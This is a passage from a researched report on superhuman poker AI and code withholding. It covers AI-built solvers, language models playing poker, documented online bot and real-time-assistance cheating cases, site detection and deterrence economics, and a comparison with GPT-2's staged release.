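This was one student's experience, and agents have improved a lot since. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, November 2026) describes a program for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Healey wrote none of the code by hand. Over 14 days, one long Claude Opus 5.5 session directed about 430 other agents. The work would have cost about $3,500 at standard prices, not counting 15,000 processor-hours, which is slightly more than the Pluribus blueprint took. The program solves more levels in both standard collections than any earlier program, including 24 that none had solved.

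Unlike poker, Sokoban has no hidden information, but a program can check a solution by playing it through, so agents can tell whether a change has helped. In the last betting round of a poker hand, a program can likewise calculate exactly how exploitable a strategy is, so current agents could probably write a good solver for that round. A complete no-limit program is harder because nobody can calculate its exploitability, though test matches against GTO Wizard AI would give agents a target.

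Students are already building poker bots with AI help. In November 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the trading firm Citadel Securities held a national bot-building contest with a $100,000 prize. The Sequoia partner who proposed it said that AI models can write most code, so the best people now stand out by their creativity and their choice of problems (Sreedhar, 2026, *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*).

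### Language models that play poker themselves

A language model can also play without anyone writing a poker program. In late 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of them handled the game well but struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic. The contest lasted 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. That is too few to establish which model was best.

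Provost and colleagues ran a better test in early 2026, in which each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI without tools or special instructions. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362 mbb/game, about twice as much as a program that always folds. GPT-5.3 lost 160, roughly what Slumbot had lost in 2022.

GPT-5.3 still misread its own cards about 2% of the time, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It also raised too predictably, so a clever opponent could often guess what it held. Each hand took more than five minutes and cost about 21 cents. A player who wins 50 mbb/game at blinds of $1 and $2 earns 10 cents a hand, so at those stakes the model would have cost more than it won.

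Li and colleagues then gave the models written advice. Experienced players on the team compiled a library covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. Before each decision, an ordinary program identifies the model's situation, shows it only the relevant advice and rules out the worst actions. The model chooses from the remaining actions.

| Model | Loss to GTO Wizard AI alone (mbb/game) | Loss with the advice |
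|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

The four specialists lost 147 mbb/game to Libratus. If GTO Wizard AI is about as strong as Libratus, GPT-5.5 with the advice did better than they did. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, and GTO Wizard AI does not try to exploit predictable play, as a good human would. Li and colleagues published their code, which needs no training or solver, in May 2026. Anyone who can pay for a leading language model can run it, and the models have improved since.

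### How long the delay lasted

The delay depends heavily on which program and what standard of proof one chooses.

| Withheld code | First public counterpart | Time since the original | Evidence that the counterpart is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (early 2017) | *DeepHoldem*, about June 2018 | Little more than a year | Weak |
| Libratus (2017) | GTO Wizard AI, 2022 | About five years | Good, against another program |
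| Pluribus (July 2019) | Several projects on GitHub | Unclear | None |
| ReBeL (2020) | GTO Wizard AI, 2022 | About two years | Good, against another program |

In heads-up no-limit, outsiders had a rough substitute within about a year and a half and a very strong one within about five. Nobody outside the original project is known to have published a six-player match against professionals in the more than seven years since Pluribus.

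Someone probably had such a program earlier than these figures indicate, since anyone winning money with a private copy would have had good reason to keep it secret. From about 2015, before any of this code existed, a cheat who only wanted advice on difficult hands could have used a commercial solver.

Withholding also did not cause all of the delay. An outsider with the DeepStack team's code but not its trained networks would still have had to solve millions of poker situations, and the result might have been no better than Slumbot. Withholding probably mattered most for Pluribus, because anyone with its code could have trained a copy in eight days. The lack of a proven copy fits that view, but it could also mean that people built good copies and never published them.

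## Bots and real-time assistance in online poker since 2004

If anyone built a good private copy of Pluribus to win money, the poker sites' investigators and the players it faced were best placed to discover it. The cases they have made public go back to 2004, long before any program could beat top professionals at no-limit. Nobody has shown that a cheat in these cases used code or a trained strategy from DeepStack, Libratus, Pluribus or ReBeL. In 2005, a journalist did trace cheats' software to a research group, but the software came from Alberta's early programs.

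### Bots that followed written rules

Ray Bornert, a programmer who had worked on casino software, began selling a bot called WinHoldEm in early 2004. Kushner (2005) described it as the first on the market in the Wired article *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot*. The $25 version only analyzed hands, while $200 bought a year's use of a version that played by itself and let several users at one table share their cards.

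WinHoldEm had little poker skill of its own. It ran the cards and bets through yes-or-no formulas to decide whether to call, raise or bet everything. Most customers wrote their own formulas, often from poker manuals, and swapped them on forums. In Bornert's first test in autumn 2003, the bot played a $5 tournament overnight and won $30. Bornert wouldn't tell Kushner how many customers he had. Sites began scanning for the program within weeks of its launch and threw users out, some before they could withdraw their money, but Kushner gives no totals.

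Kushner also reported that hackers had extracted the University of Alberta's code from commercial products such as Poker Academy, and that other bots used it. Jonathan Schaeffer of the university had licensed his team's software to the makers of those products. Kushner doesn't name the hackers or their bots, or give any winnings, so the claim is hard to check. If he was right, a licensee could expose the code to cheats just by selling a program that contained it, even though buyers of Poker Academy never received the source code.

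Simple rules were enough to win at low stakes. In *PokerPirate*, Izbicki describes a bot that he ran on small no-limit tournaments in 2005 and 2006. He chose these tournaments because simple techniques would work there. The bot never made a profit in $1 tournaments, where the site kept 25 cents of each dollar. In tournaments that cost $5 plus a 50-cent fee, it returned about 10% over 2,000 games, or roughly $1,100, which was about what he had spent on developing it. He then turned the bot off and published its source code.

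Another developer, Matt Mazur, wrote in *Poker Bot Q&A Round 1* (2009) that he ran a bot for 23 months before PokerStars caught him. In *Poker Bots*, he published the bot's profits from heads-up no-limit tournaments for September 2008, the last full month before the site closed his account. He advised other developers that "an exploitative strategy will trump an optimal strategy," so he did not want a near-perfect program like Cepheus, which doesn't look for its opponents' mistakes.

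Most bots were much worse than these two. Darse Billings, a former member of the Alberta group who advised PokerStars and its rival Full Tilt, said that more than 90% of bots were losing money (Dance, 2011, *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling*, The New York Times). The better ones probably stayed private. A developer who called himself Matr0x told TechRadar that he worked in a group of five who designed their own bots and shared them with nobody. Programmers did share basic tools for connecting a bot to a site.

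### Ten accounts on PokerStars and 5,000 copies of a bot

In 2010 Bryan Taylor, a professional player, noticed that three of his regular opponents on PokerStars played suspiciously alike. He alerted the site, which found ten bots, closed the accounts in July and returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost to them. Taylor later took a job with PokerStars.

Players on Two Plus Two, a large poker forum, also examined the ten accounts, and a company that tracked players' results found them "virtually identical," according to Marcus (2010). The accounts had moved down together from blinds of $1 and $2 to blinds of $0.25 and $0.50. In one common situation, every account either bet all its chips or made a smaller bet as a bluff, and after the smaller bet it folded to any raise.

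An opponent who noticed this could have raised every smaller bet and taken the pot. A program playing close to an equilibrium would not have this weakness, so the bots were probably following hand-written rules. Nobody published their code, but they can't have come from Cepheus or any later program, because none of those existed yet.

Shanky Technologies openly sold a similar product, the Holdem Poker Bot, for $129 a year. Its co-founder Brian Jetter told Dance that the company had sold 5,000 copies since early 2008. Jetter's figure doesn't show how many people cheated, because some buyers only wanted to experiment with strategies. Full Tilt cracked down on the bot in October 2010. Jetter said the site banned more than 400 of his customers and seized more than $50,000 from them, which he called a conservative estimate. Full Tilt did not comment.

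Jetter added that Full Tilt was giving up at least $70,000 a month in fees from his customers' bots. He had an interest in persuading other sites to leave his customers alone, but the figure is plausible because a bot that plays all night pays fees even when it loses.

### A student business in Omsk

By 2012 a group in the Siberian city of Omsk had a far better program. The group's founders were students who had started by playing online themselves. According to an extract from Bloomberg Businessweek's investigation in Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024), they borrowed money from their parents, staked friends for a share of the profits, and within a year or two had about 50 students playing through the night.

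They then wrote a bot called "the brain" and entered it in the 2012 and 2013 computer poker competitions. It beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and Alberta, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024). People who made their living from bots had therefore caught up with the leading research groups before Alberta released Cepheus's code and before anyone had a superhuman no-limit program.

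Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel said on the podcast that the best academic bots of that period were "a bit of a laughingstock" among top players. That is unfair to the limit programs, since Polaris had narrowly beaten professionals in 2008, but it is closer to the truth for no-limit, the form most people played for money.

The group, which others called Bot Farm Corporation, ran the bot itself at first. It then let partners use the bot for a share of their winnings and eventually sold it to anyone who would pay. Chellel met three of the creators in Armenia. They told him they wanted to become part of the solution, and they had a newer business to promote, so their account of their success deserves some caution.

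That business, Deeplay, started in 2020 and makes bots that fill empty seats for poker operators so that customers can always find a game. Most of the operators who use them are private online clubs. Chellel told Will, a PokerNews editor, in the site's *Behind the Curtain* that he thinks new poker sites use them too. Operators that use these bots won't include them in their figures on cheating.

Players who lose to a bot can seldom be sure of it. *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that in 2013 a Russian professional known as Feruell took offence at another player's boasting in a chatroom and questioned whether the man could play poker at all. The man challenged him to a match, and Feruell lost about $20,000 in a few hundred hands. He suspected that his opponent had used a bot. He may have been right, but a few hundred hands are far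 too few to rule out bad luck.

### The Swedish case

In February 2013 Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling company, froze 14 poker accounts after a player complained. The company told the police that the account holders had used illegal means to gain an advantage, according to Card Player's *Svenska Spel Suspends 14 Online Poker Accounts*, and a representative confirmed that a bot was involved. The accounts had won more than $1.8 million in the previous year but held only about $108,000, according to *Svenska Spel closes 14 accounts involved in cheating allegations* (2013). The company could therefore have recovered only about 6% of the winnings from the accounts.

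Swedish prosecutors also charged five people who had designed a bot and used it on Svenska Spel. A district court convicted them of aggravated fraud and gave them probation. An appeals court agreed that using the bot was misleading but overturned the convictions on a question of proof, according to Card Player's *Swedish Court Overturns Poker Bot Convictions*. More than 25,000 players got back about $450,000, or $18 each on average. Card Player dates this bot's play from 2013, but the 14 accounts had won most of their money before then, so the two reports may not cover exactly the same play.

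The five defendants had written their own program. Nobody has publicly connected it to a research group's code.

### Account closures and solvers, 2019 to 2024

Sites began to publish more figures in 2019, though they said little about the software. In April partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts and returned $735,000 to players, according to Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019). A fraud team trained by former professionals looked for suspicious play. Later that month Winning Poker Network, which includes the site Americas Cardroom, published the names of eight disabled accounts and of the players it had refunded. Its forum representative, ACR Rep, announced this in *Important annoucnement from WPN* (2019).

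Real-time assistance became a major public issue in September 2020, when former housemates of Fedor Kruse, a German player who streamed his games, accused him of cheating. Card Player later reported their allegation that he played on one computer while running solvers on another. According to *GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance* (2020), the second computer, his "dream machine," held answers to thousands of situations that a solver had worked out in advance. GGNetwork, the network behind the site GGPoker, had hosted many of the games. *GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings* (2020) puts his winnings with the machine at $90,000.

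If the allegations are correct, Kruse needed only prepared answers to look up, not a program that could play a whole hand by itself. The housemates' account doesn't involve any program from a research group.

At the end of that month, GGPoker announced that it had banned 40 accounts for real-time assistance and warned 40 more. It confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of the banned accounts, an average of about $90,000 each, to return to players. The site didn't name the account holders, as Card Player pointed out, and in 2022 players were still guessing who they were. That April, the professional Alex Foxen publicly accused a leading tournament player of using real-time assistance and of being among those GGPoker had banned. Foxen conceded that there was not much "ironclad proof."

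888poker's published cases mostly involved bots. In 2023 the site closed 161 accounts and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers, according to Pilkington in *Latest Gambling News*, an average of about $2,250 per closed account and $89 per customer. In 2024 it paid more than $250,000 to players who had lost to bots or real-time assistance, according to PokerNews' *Top Stories of 2024 #3*.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

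In January 2025, José "Nacho" Barbero, a professional sponsored by Americas Cardroom, was accused of cheating after he posted a picture on Instagram that showed GTO Wizard, a commercial solver, open between his poker tables. According to Emils in *What Happened In Barbero's RTA Saga*, Barbero said he was checking hands for players he backed financially, not for his own game. He was cleared of cheating, so even a picture of a solver open beside a game in progress didn't establish that the player had used it to cheat.

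GGPoker had closed another 31 accounts by March, this time working with GTO Wizard, according to PokerNews' *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. The official reason was a violation of fair play rules. Card Player inferred that the players had used real-time assistance, which seems likely given GTO Wizard's involvement. That involvement doesn't show that they had used its product, since the company could have helped to analyze their play.

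In June 2025 a Two Plus Two user called bob19123 described a ring of more than 130 suspected bots on the site WPT Global. He had spent four months collecting evidence and sending it to the site's security team. WPT Global eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated funds, according to *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025). The site paid him a reward of about $3.85 per bot, some $500 in all, but did not refund his losses.

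In the costliest case of 2026, attackers used third-party software to see online players' screens, including their private cards, and needed no poker program. A cybersecurity specialist revealed the attacks in September. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that they went back two years and allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players. One victim, Ignacio Morón, estimated that he had lost between $100,000 and $200,000 to a single account, including $60,000 within 15 minutes. One site had already banned that account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players.

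Players may have lost up to $4 million in all, according to *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026). That is more than three times what GGPoker confiscated in 2020. Someone who can see his opponents' cards has little use for an equilibrium strategy, which is designed for playing without seeing them.

In October an anonymous analyst alleged that bots had largely taken over tournaments on QQPK, a new site aimed mostly at Asian players. The analyst examined 24 million player-hands from three months and concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of them, or 73%. Mullan reports in *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (2026) that the analyst published 11,469 account names for others to check. An earlier investigation on Two Plus Two had flagged 2,587 accounts. QQPK had banned 724 by then and promised $300,000 in compensation.

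The analyst tested the method on a similarly large set of PokerStars tournaments, where the same filters flagged nobody. When the analyst loosened them considerably, they flagged three people, who looked like ordinary recreational players. The filters therefore seem unlikely to flag many humans. PokerStars could still have had bots, because the filters might miss bots that behave differently. Nobody has independently confirmed the QQPK figures or identified the software, and the forum investigators said they weren't claiming to have proof that the operator was involved.

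### Where the cheats' software came from

| Case | Software, as far as anyone has shown | Link to a research project |
|---|---|---|
| WinHoldEm (2004–2005) | Formulas that users wrote | None shown |
| Other bots that Kushner mentions (2005) | Code extracted from licensed products | Alberta, on Kushner's word |
| PokerStars, ten accounts (2010) | Probably hand-written rules | None shown |
| Shanky (2008–2010) | A commercial bot with strategies that users could change | None shown |
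| Bot Farm Corporation (from about 2012) | The group's own program | None shown |
| Svenska Spel, five defendants | The defendants' own program | None shown |
| Kruse (2020) | Solvers, according to his accusers | No direct link shown |
| GGPoker (2020 and 2025) | Not identified | None shown |
| partypoker (2019), 888poker (2023), WPT Global (2025), QQPK (2026) | Not identified | None shown |
| Private cards exposed (2026) | Software for viewing screens | None |

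The dates largely rule out a link between the early cases and the superhuman poker AI projects. Nobody in 2010 could have copied Pluribus, and the brain was beating academic programs four years before DeepStack played professionals. A link is possible in the later cases, but the record contains no positive evidence of one.

It would also be hard to link a banned bot to a research program. A site that closes a bot's account has a record of its bets but usually not its code. Investigators could compare those bets with the match logs that the research groups published, as programmers did to check their copies of DeepStack. But strong programs tend to play alike because they come close to an equilibrium, so a resemblance wouldn't prove copying, and the figures for banned accounts might include a working Pluribus that no one had identified.

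Published algorithms are even harder to rule out. Anyone could read about CFR long before 2015, and the makers of the brain may well have done so. The research also helped produce commercial solvers, partly through Oskari Tammelin's work, so some of it probably reached people who cheat with real-time assistance. Withholding the code for Pluribus or ReBeL could not have prevented that, because the solvers were already on sale.

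The record suggests that cheats seldom lacked a strong enough program. Izbicki made money with simple rules, and the PokerStars bots made money with a rule that a careful opponent could have exploited. Chellel told PokerNews in 2024 that getting software to play "basically unbeatable poker" was not difficult. The bot makers he met were proudest of keeping a winning business going for years. By then, code from Carnegie Mellon or Facebook would have helped with the part of the job they found easier. In 2017 or 2019, strong no-limit programs were scarcer and the code would have been more useful to them.

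### Why the figures cannot measure cheating

Sites can count only the cheats they catch:

$$\text{accounts closed} = \text{accounts cheating} \times \text{share detected}.$$

888poker closed 161 bot accounts in 2023, but nobody outside the company can tell what share of its bots that was, and the company may not know either. The total would be 322 if it caught half of them and 1,610 if it caught a tenth. Mazur ran a bot on PokerStars for 23 months, which shows that even a large site could miss one for a long time.

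The number of closures can also rise while cheating falls. GGNetwork credited "upgraded detection methods" for the users it found in September 2020. Its 40 bans show that it had started to look harder, shortly after a public scandal, but not that real-time assistance had become more common that month. The fall in 888poker's payments between 2023 and 2024 could mean fewer cheats, lower stakes, faster detection or more bots that the site missed.

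Outside counts can differ widely from a site's own. QQPK's 724 bans are about 6% of the names on the analyst's list. The analyst may have flagged some people wrongly, and QQPK may have banned more accounts since, but errors would have to be very common to close a gap that wide. Several of the best-known cases, including the ten PokerStars accounts, Svenska Spel and WPT Global, began with complaints from players, so the sites' own systems had not been enough.

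The sums of money are also hard to compare, because the sites report different things. The accounts at Svenska Spel had won $1.8 million, while GGPoker reported the $1,175,305 it could still seize from 13 of its 40 banned accounts, and 888poker reported the $362,893 it returned to customers. A site that catches a bot early may have little to refund, so a small sum can be a sign of good detection.

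The sites also have a stake in what they publish. Customers who see a large number of bans may conclude that the site is vigilant or that it is full of bots. Some operators publish nothing, and those that use bots to fill their tables have good reason to stay silent. The sites rarely publish the evidence behind a ban, so outsiders can't check how many of the banned players were innocent.

Even a perfect count of cheating cases would not show whether withholding code had reduced cheating, because that depends on how many cases there would have been if the researchers had released it. Alberta's release of the Cepheus code in 2015 might have provided a comparison, but hardly anyone was still playing heads-up limit for money. Commercial solvers also went on sale at about that time, and computing became cheaper over the following years. Either change could have increased cheating in every form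 of poker, whatever the research groups did with their code.

Independent counts may now become rarer. In October 2026 GGPoker banned the tracking tools that players run alongside its software, citing security, which was understandable after the attacks on players' screens. But the QQPK analyst had relied on such tools, as had Patrick Howard, a poker coach who reviewed 32,780 hands and flagged the player at the centre of those attacks.

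## How poker sites and software sellers limit cheating

Poker sites had to deal with cheats who already had software, whatever the research groups did with their code. They ban certain programs, look for suspicious play and seize cheats' money. On Reddit in 2017, Sandholm and Brown argued that sites "just have to detect bots with a high enough probability" to make running them unprofitable. They thought this was probably achievable because a site that catches a bot confiscates its whole bankroll.

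### How often a site has to catch a bot

Suppose a bot wins $w$ dollars an hour, and the site catches it on average $r$ times per hour of play. Each time, the owner loses the balance $B$ in the account and pays a cost $C$ to set up a replacement. If he withdraws his winnings as they come in, the bot pays only when

$$w > r(B + C).$$

A bot that wins 50 mbb/game at blinds of $0.25 and $0.50, and plays 200 hands an hour, makes $5 an hour before fees. If the owner keeps $1,000 in the account and can replace the bot for free, the break-even value of $r$ is 5/1,000, or one detection per 200 hours. A bot that plays ten hours a day would break even if it lasted 20 days on average. Mazur's bot lasted 23 months on PokerStars, or about 700 hours even at an hour a day, but one bot is weak evidence about the average.

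Higher stakes don't much change how often a site has to catch a bot, because the winnings and the balance needed to play grow together. But if a stronger program doubles the bot's winnings at the same stakes, the site has to catch it every 100 hours instead of every 200. Releasing a better program therefore makes the sites' job harder even if their detection works as well as before.

Delays in withdrawing money help the sites. Suppose the owner can cash out only every $T$ hours and loses any winnings still in the account when the site catches him. The chance that the bot survives that long is $e^{-rT}$, so it pays only when

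$$e^{-rT}\,wT > (1-e^{-rT})(B + C).$$

With $T = 200$, the owner in the example either gains or loses $1,000, so he can expect to profit only if the bot is more likely than not to survive. One detection per 289 hours is then enough to stop him.

The money sites return to players gives a rough idea of the balances they seize from typical bots, which they don't publish. Dance reported that PokerStars returned more than $57,000 after it found ten bots in 2010. Metamandrill reports that partypoker closed 291 accounts in 2024 and returned $71,771. According to European Business Magazine, an unnamed operator banned 98 accounts in January 2026, within hours of a social media post about a bot farm, and redistributed $156,446. The partypoker and 2026 figures are secondhand. The last column shows how often a site would need to catch a bot that wins $5 an hour, if the average refund equalled the balance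 the bot lost.

| Operator | Average returned per account | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PokerStars (2010) | About $5,700 | Once per 1,140 hours |
| Unnamed operator (January 2026) | $1,596 | Once per 319 hours |
| partypoker (2024) | $247 | Once per 49 hours |

The low figure for partypoker could mean that it caught bots before they had won much, or that their owners kept little money in the accounts, in which case a ban would have been a weak deterrent.

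### Where the deterrent weakens

Cheap replacement accounts are the most obvious problem. If the owner keeps only $200 in each account and can replace it for free, the site has to catch him every 40 hours. Identity checks help by raising the cost of replacing an account, $C$.

Running many accounts doesn't change the calculation if the site catches each one separately, since the winnings and the losses both multiply. But bots running the same program tend to play alike, and PokerStars found its ten together. If catching any one of $N$ accounts exposes them all, each account is at risk $N$ times as often, and the condition becomes

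$$w > N r(B + C).$$

With ten accounts, the site needs to catch each one independently only once per 2,000 hours.

On the other hand, many accounts can share the cost of developing a bot. Mazur pointed out that someone who spends 500 hours on a bot that makes $500 has earned a dollar an hour. The development cost isn't part of $C$, because a ban doesn't destroy the program, but it can deter people from starting. If those 500 hours are worth $20 each, a bot that clears $2.50 an hour after bans needs 4,000 hours of play to earn back the $10,000. Twenty accounts could do that in 200 hours each, and someone who downloads a finished program avoids most of the cost.

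A human helper who clicks the buttons is harder to distinguish from an honest player, but has to be paid. If the scheme wins $5 an hour, almost any wage makes it pointless. At stakes twenty times higher, the same win rate earns $100 an hour, which easily covers a $15 wage. This may be one reason the sums in cases of real-time assistance (RTA) have been so large.

The argument also assumes that the site wants to catch bots. A bot pays fees for as long as it plays, and the site loses those fees when it closes the account. Dance reported in 2011 that people could play at more than 600 sites, and the bot seller Brian Jetter told him that some of them tolerated bots. At such a site $r$ is close to zero, so the threat of losing the balance deters very little. Jetter was selling bots for use on these sites, so he had reason to exaggerate their tolerance.

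### Rules about software

The simplest control is a list of banned programs. In August 2015, PokerStars tightened its rules so that, while its software was open, players could consult only reference material that was "basic in nature", such as simple charts of starting hands (PokerStars, 2015). Red Star Poker says the security team of its network, iPoker, also monitors the active processes on players' computers during play.

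GGPoker announced a much broader ban on 15 October 2026, after the attacks that exposed players' private cards. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) lists ten banned programs. They include trackers, which record hands and opponents' statistics, as well as Jurojin and Intuitive Tables, the two table managers the attackers had compromised. GGPoker's software will no longer run while any of the ten is open, even if the player is using it for another site. To get a program off the list, its developer must remove all compatibility with GGPoker's network.

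Patrickson points out in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban* that GGPoker's original announcement contained no scale of penalties, warning period or appeal route. GGPoker partly addressed this in a later statement, which said that from 1 December players would see an automatic warning and could be suspended temporarily or banned permanently if they ignored it. The company also promised to improve its own tools for playing several tables at once. Miller (2026) adds in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* that ordinary window managers such as PowerToys remain allowed.

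Checks like these can find software only on the computer that runs the poker client, so they would not have found the second computer that Fedor Kruse's housemates said he used. GGPoker's new Screen Guard hides the tables from screenshots, recordings and remote viewing. This can protect an honest player from someone spying on his screen. It could also stop a bot from reading the cards, but Patrickson reports that the feature is optional, so a bot's owner can leave it off.

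### Checking how people play

Sites also have a record of every hand, which a cheat can't hide from them. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, a British standard on collusion and cheating, suggests that they look for:

- players who often share tables, or who play at the same table from one address
- chip dumping, in which one player deliberately loses to another
- unusual playing statistics

GGPoker is adding a system that flags unusually high win rates. Such a system should work much better against people who can see their opponents' cards than against ordinary bots. Detecting an edge of 50 mbb/game takes about 444,000 hands, but a cheat who wins 1,000 mbb/game would stand out after about 1,100. A site can't ban everyone who passes a 95% test, because about 2,500 of every 100,000 honest players who break even in the long run would pass it by luck. The site needs a much stricter threshold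 or other evidence.

A site can compare a player's decisions with a solver's output, checking whether he bets, calls and folds in similar situations at frequencies closer to equilibrium than a person could plausibly manage. Sandholm and Brown said that humans could handle only one or two bet sizes well, while their program balanced ten and bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. A bot that played like this would be conspicuous. But solver users often consider only two or three bet sizes, and honest professionals spend years learning to imitate solvers. A close match is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak proof of cheating by itself.

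PokerStars has a 50-person integrity team and claims a 95% "proactive" detection rate for bots and real-time assistance (RTA), according to Moguldom. This probably means that, of the cheats PokerStars caught, it found 95% before anyone complained, not that it catches 95% of all cheats. Calculating deterrence requires knowing how long a typical bot plays before the site catches it, which the figure doesn't show.

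### What solver sellers can do

A company that sells a solver can tell customers not to use it during play. For example, the seller of *PLO Trainer*, a study tool for another form of poker, explains in *Can I use the PLO Trainer while Playing Online Poker?* that customers must close it completely before they open any poker site, and warns that operators may act against them otherwise. This makes the rule clear to honest customers, but it won't stop a cheat unless someone can check whether the tool is in use.

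Sellers whose solvers run online can do more to detect cheating, because they know what each customer looked up and when. Card Player reports that modern platforms log these queries and compare them with records of hands to tell real-time use from later study. The comparison works because the same cards rarely come up by chance. There are 22,100 possible sets of three shared cards, so if someone playing four tables studies a random set, the chance that it matches the cards on one of those tables is about one in 5,500. One match could be a coincidence, but not a series of matches, each within seconds of the player's decision.

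GGPoker worked with GTO Wizard when it closed 31 accounts in 2025, although the companies are not known to have published the evidence. Cooperating helps a seller's business because sites are more likely to tolerate a product if its maker helps them catch people who misuse it. But the maker of a free solver that runs on a player's own computer cannot help in this way because it has no queries to share, and anyone can remove a safeguard from open-source code.

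### Seizures, refunds and bans at other sites

Poker sites deter cheating by seizing cheats' balances, and they compensate the victims with refunds. A cheat loses the same amount even if the site refunds the money slowly or keeps it. Perhaps for this reason, players complain about refunds more than about almost anything else the sites do after a ban.

The forum user who reported more than 130 suspected bots to WPT Global in 2025 had waited months to learn how many accounts the company had banned and when players would get their money. According to the website Poker Academy, which has no known connection to Alberta's old training program, a company representative called Jack replied that refunds typically take three months or more. Jack also said the company had evidence that Hand2Note, a popular tracker, had worked with the bot maker Deeplay to collect data and run bots. If that is true,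 it supports GGPoker's ban on trackers, but players had also used trackers to gather evidence against bots.

WPT Global knew of the demand for openness, and a staff member said in *An Inside Look*, an article about how the site keeps its games fair, that the company wanted to be more transparent and was working on something to share. WPT Global returned roughly $166,885 to players between January and May 2025, according to Moguldom.

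Conneller reported that Americas Cardroom had refused refunds for the 2026 attacks on players' screens. Another site had repaid the victims of one suspected attacker. A player's chance of getting money back therefore depends partly on the site.

A ban also deters less if the cheat can continue on another site. Someone had warned two sites about that attacker's account, and Richards says that one of them banned it but doesn't say what the other did. If sites shared a ban list, a cheat who was caught would lose his future winnings on all of them. But if one site banned a player by mistake, the others could exclude him too.

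Sites with the same owner can share bans more easily. GGPoker bought the World Series of Poker, the best-known series of live tournaments, in 2024. When a player asked whether the 31 people banned in 2025 would be barred from it, GGPoker ambassador Fedor Holz answered, "That's the plan, and that's what will happen." *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* noted that the company had not officially confirmed this. Such a ban would hurt a well-known professional far more than losing his account balance, but it would not affect the owner of an anonymous bot.

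### Researchers on the sites' side

Some researchers helped sites catch the kind of programs they had studied. Darse Billings, a former member of the Alberta group, became Full Tilt's chief of data analytics and later a consultant to both Full Tilt and PokerStars. Dance doesn't describe Billings's methods, understandably, since a detailed account would also have helped cheats.

The Alberta group published research on collusion, in which players at the same table secretly cooperate. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013), Parisa Mazrooei, Christopher Archibald and Michael Bowling proposed measuring how each player's actions affect the other players' expected winnings. Two players who consistently help each other at everyone else's expense stand out, even if investigators don't know how they are cooperating. The method is also useful against bots, because one owner may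 have several at a table.

### What regulators require

In October 2015, nine months after the University of Alberta released Cepheus, Britain's Gambling Commission asked licensed poker sites about collusion, bots and other software. It said it wanted to know whether its existing rules were sufficient. Its *Commission reviewing peer-to-peer poker* (2015) doesn't mention Cepheus.

The Gambling Commission's current rules cover most of the controls described above. Sites must say which software they permit, try to deter, prevent and detect the use of any other software, and tell customers how to report suspected cheats. They must also keep records that allow investigations and be able to suspend accounts. A site that runs its own bots must clearly tell customers, which would apply to bots that fill empty seats. The guidance also recommends warning customers who use a bot that others may be able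 to exploit the bot.

Poker sites must meet the Gambling Commission's standards to hold a licence. In reply to a request for information about GGPoker, the commission said that approved independent test houses check products against these standards. The standards on cheating and software require sites to monitor how well their own procedures work, but not to reach a minimum detection rate or publish how many cheats they catch. A site can therefore comply without publishing the numbers outsiders would need to judge whether bots are still profitable.

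Many players also use sites under weaker supervision. According to a legal column in Card Player, GGPoker was licensed in Curaçao, where there was little oversight, so a player's rights depended mostly on his contract with the site. Miller reports that GGPoker has no supplier or manufacturer approval in any regulated American poker market. It obtained a manufacturer's licence in Pennsylvania in 2021 but later withdrew it. QQPK, where an analyst alleged that bots played most tournament hands, is licensed by Anjouan, an island in the Comoros.

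## Comparison with the staged release of other AI systems

Poker sites might have prepared better for programs like Pluribus if the researchers had released them on a schedule announced in advance. Other AI developers have tried this, and call it staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes it as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined period. Between steps, the developer tries to reduce risk, for example by watching for misuse and studying possible harms. Publishing some parts of a system and keeping the rest private indefinitely is not staged release, because there is no later step to prepare for.

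None of the major poker projects used staged release in this sense. The University of Alberta made Cepheus's code and strategy available more or less at once. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm gave no date or condition for reconsidering their decision to withhold the code, and Facebook didn't mention a later release in its announcement. The DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL teams are not known to have planned further steps either.

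*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the question of how to release research into what to release, when, and to whom. The poker groups mainly decided what to release, while OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began a few months before the Pluribus paper appeared, was mainly about when.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs, in four sizes. In February 2019 it released the smallest and withheld the others because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

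| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper | – |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report, a model agreement for research partners | 6.72 |
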